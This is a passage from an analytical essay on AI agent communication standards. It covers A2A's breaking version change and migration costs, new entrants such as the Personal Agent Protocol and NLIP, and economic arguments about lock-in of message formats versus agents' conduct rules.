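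Together, these small changes affect every stage of an exchange. Suppose an old agent needs a new one to plan a delivery route. It reads the new agent's card and looks for a single address where there is now a list. If its owner has given it the address directly, it sends a command that the new agent doesn't recognise. If someone fixes the command, the reply arrives without the label that the old agent uses to tell text from a file. If that is fixed too, the old agent may wait for "completed" and fail to recognise "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED".

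Adopters had to rewrite all the code that read these messages. Those using the Python kit also had to replace its ready-made application classes, create connections with a different function and check streamed replies in a new way. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide describes the rest of the Python work as "mechanical but wide".

No large system changes all at once, so many firms had to run both versions. If 70 per cent of agents have moved to the new version and agents meet at random, 42 per cent of meetings pair an old agent with a new one. The kits therefore include a compatibility mode that lets new agents handle version 0.3. A firm that moved alone from program A to program B lost the benefit of compatibility. But an agent that handles both message formats stays compatible, so its owner pays only for the rewrite.

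Firms doing the rewrite also had to wait for others to update the kits. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. A firm with agents in both Python and JavaScript could update its Python agents earlier but had to keep the old version running for the JavaScript ones. A2A now has kits in six languages, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises developers in its guide to plan for the gap between their releases.

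The protocol broke every existing program less than a year after its launch and still kept the support of the largest cloud companies. It could hardly have done so if its users had been deeply entrenched, so the way agents exchange messages had not yet settled in early 2026. It is probably harder to change now, because firms have built on version 1.0 in the belief that it is stable. The developers then released 1.0.1 and, by November, a trial version of 1.1. Developers usually number versions this way to signal that existing programs will keep working.

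### New entrants

Companies are still spending money on new agent protocols, which implies that they think the contest to set the standard is still open. In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, which covers how a consumer's agent deals with a business. Partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, an agent can begin as a guest and ask about stock or returns. If it needs the customer's account, the customer signs in and decides whether the agent may only read the account or also make changes.

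The new protocol builds its sessions on OAuth, an existing standard. A business can receive the agent through its web pages, through an interface based on standards such as MCP, or through an agent of its own. Meta and Sierra have therefore accepted some of the lower layers and are competing over permissions and customer relationships, which are still open. The contest over those upper layers has barely begun, since the companies had not yet published version 0.1 when they announced the protocol.

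*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) describes another protocol, NLIP. Ecma International, the formal standards body behind the JavaScript standard, approved it in December 2025. The developers of AG2, a kit for building agents, added NLIP in April 2026. AG2 has more than a million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't measure how often people use NLIP. AG2 also supports A2A, which suggests that a developer can add a second protocol without giving up the first.

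### Whether AI makes switching cheap

If NLIP's approach works, it would undermine much of the case for setting standards early. Older protocols require both sides to store information in the same structure, so a change on one side can break the other. Under NLIP, an agent sends ordinary language in a simple wrapper that states the format, such as English text. The receiver's language model then translates the content into whatever structure its own software uses, so two firms could change their internal systems as often as they liked without telling each other. AI may also reduce the work of switching by rewriting the code itself, since coding agents are good at mechanical changes like those in A2A.

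This argument is mostly right for message protocols. The approach removes much of the custom work that keeps people using a poor format. Both sides still need a shared standard so that they can recognise the wrapper, but they have to share less.

Translation also creates errors. Xing and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", in which context or exact meaning gets lost between systems. A price of £100 may include sales tax in one system and exclude it in another, and a fluent translation can hide the difference. If each translation is right 99 per cent of the time and a task passes through ten of them, about one task in ten will contain an error. A digital signature on a promise covers only the exact original text, so the agents would have to keep the original as well as the translation.

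A change can be slow even when the code is easy to write. A2A's JavaScript kit took four months to change in 2026, when capable coding agents were widely available. The delay may have come from testing or a shortage of volunteers, which faster programming would not fix. The internet's move from IPv4 to IPv6 addresses began in the 1990s and is still unfinished, although most equipment can handle both.

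Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior standard. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example in 1985, arguing that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis called this a myth. Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard, if one existed. David (1999) replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that markets correct their own failures, and that it confuses what pays one firm, given everyone else's habits, with what would be best for everyone. His answer works better for agents' conduct rules than for keyboards. An insurance company could retrain its own typists and enjoy most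 of the benefit, so its failure to do so is some evidence that the benefit was small. A firm that adopts a better bargaining rule gains little until its partners adopt it too, so its failure to switch is almost no evidence against the rule. McCloskey's question has more force for message formats, because a firm can install a translator on its own.

### Why conduct rules are harder to replace

An agent that handles two message formats can communicate with agents that use either one, but knowing two conduct rules may not be enough for it to cooperate with agents that follow them. Suppose a firm builds an agent that follows program A when it meets A and program B when it meets B. Program A cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against the new agent, but B may still cooperate. How hard it is to abandon a conduct rule therefore depends partly on how that rule treats unfamiliar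 partners, which its designers can decide at the start.

Translation helps even less when the rules divide a gain. If one rule gives buyers 60 per cent and another gives sellers 60 per cent, a translator can explain each rule to the other side, but the shares still add up to 120 per cent. One side has to accept less, and a firm that does well under the old rule has no reason to do so voluntarily.

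Contracts also make agent practice harder to change, and AI helps far more with drafting new terms than with getting consent to them. A retailer with a thousand suppliers may have agreed with each one which promises its agents will honour and which records will count as proof. An AI system could draft a thousand amendments in an afternoon, but each supplier would still have to accept, and those that gained from the existing terms would want something in return.

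Expectations are another obstacle, because announcing a new rule may not convince anyone that a firm's agents will follow it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their agents' choices closely matched a simple learning rule in which each agent expects partners to do what they did recently. Agents like these would need to see the new behaviour several times before relying on it. That would take little time among agents that remember five deals and trade constantly, but it could take months between firms whose agents meet only once a quarter.

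The difficulty of changing a habit is least predictable when the habit comes from training. The Llama 3.1 groups that drifted back to their favoured letter did so because of how the model responded to its history, and their owners could not have fixed that by changing a message format. A firm may be able to override such a leaning with written instructions, but nobody knows how reliably that works when large sums are at stake. The model's developer has much more power, because it can release a new version that changes the leanings of every agent running on the model, whether or not the agents' owners notice.

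Leading firms can therefore preserve or replace a conduct rule in two ways. Some train the models, and some will occupy the hubs of agent commerce. Passaro and colleagues found that a small share of committed agents at hubs could overturn a convention. If leading firms support correcting a bad rule, the change could be easy. If they profit from the rule, cheap software will not help the smaller firms that want to leave it.
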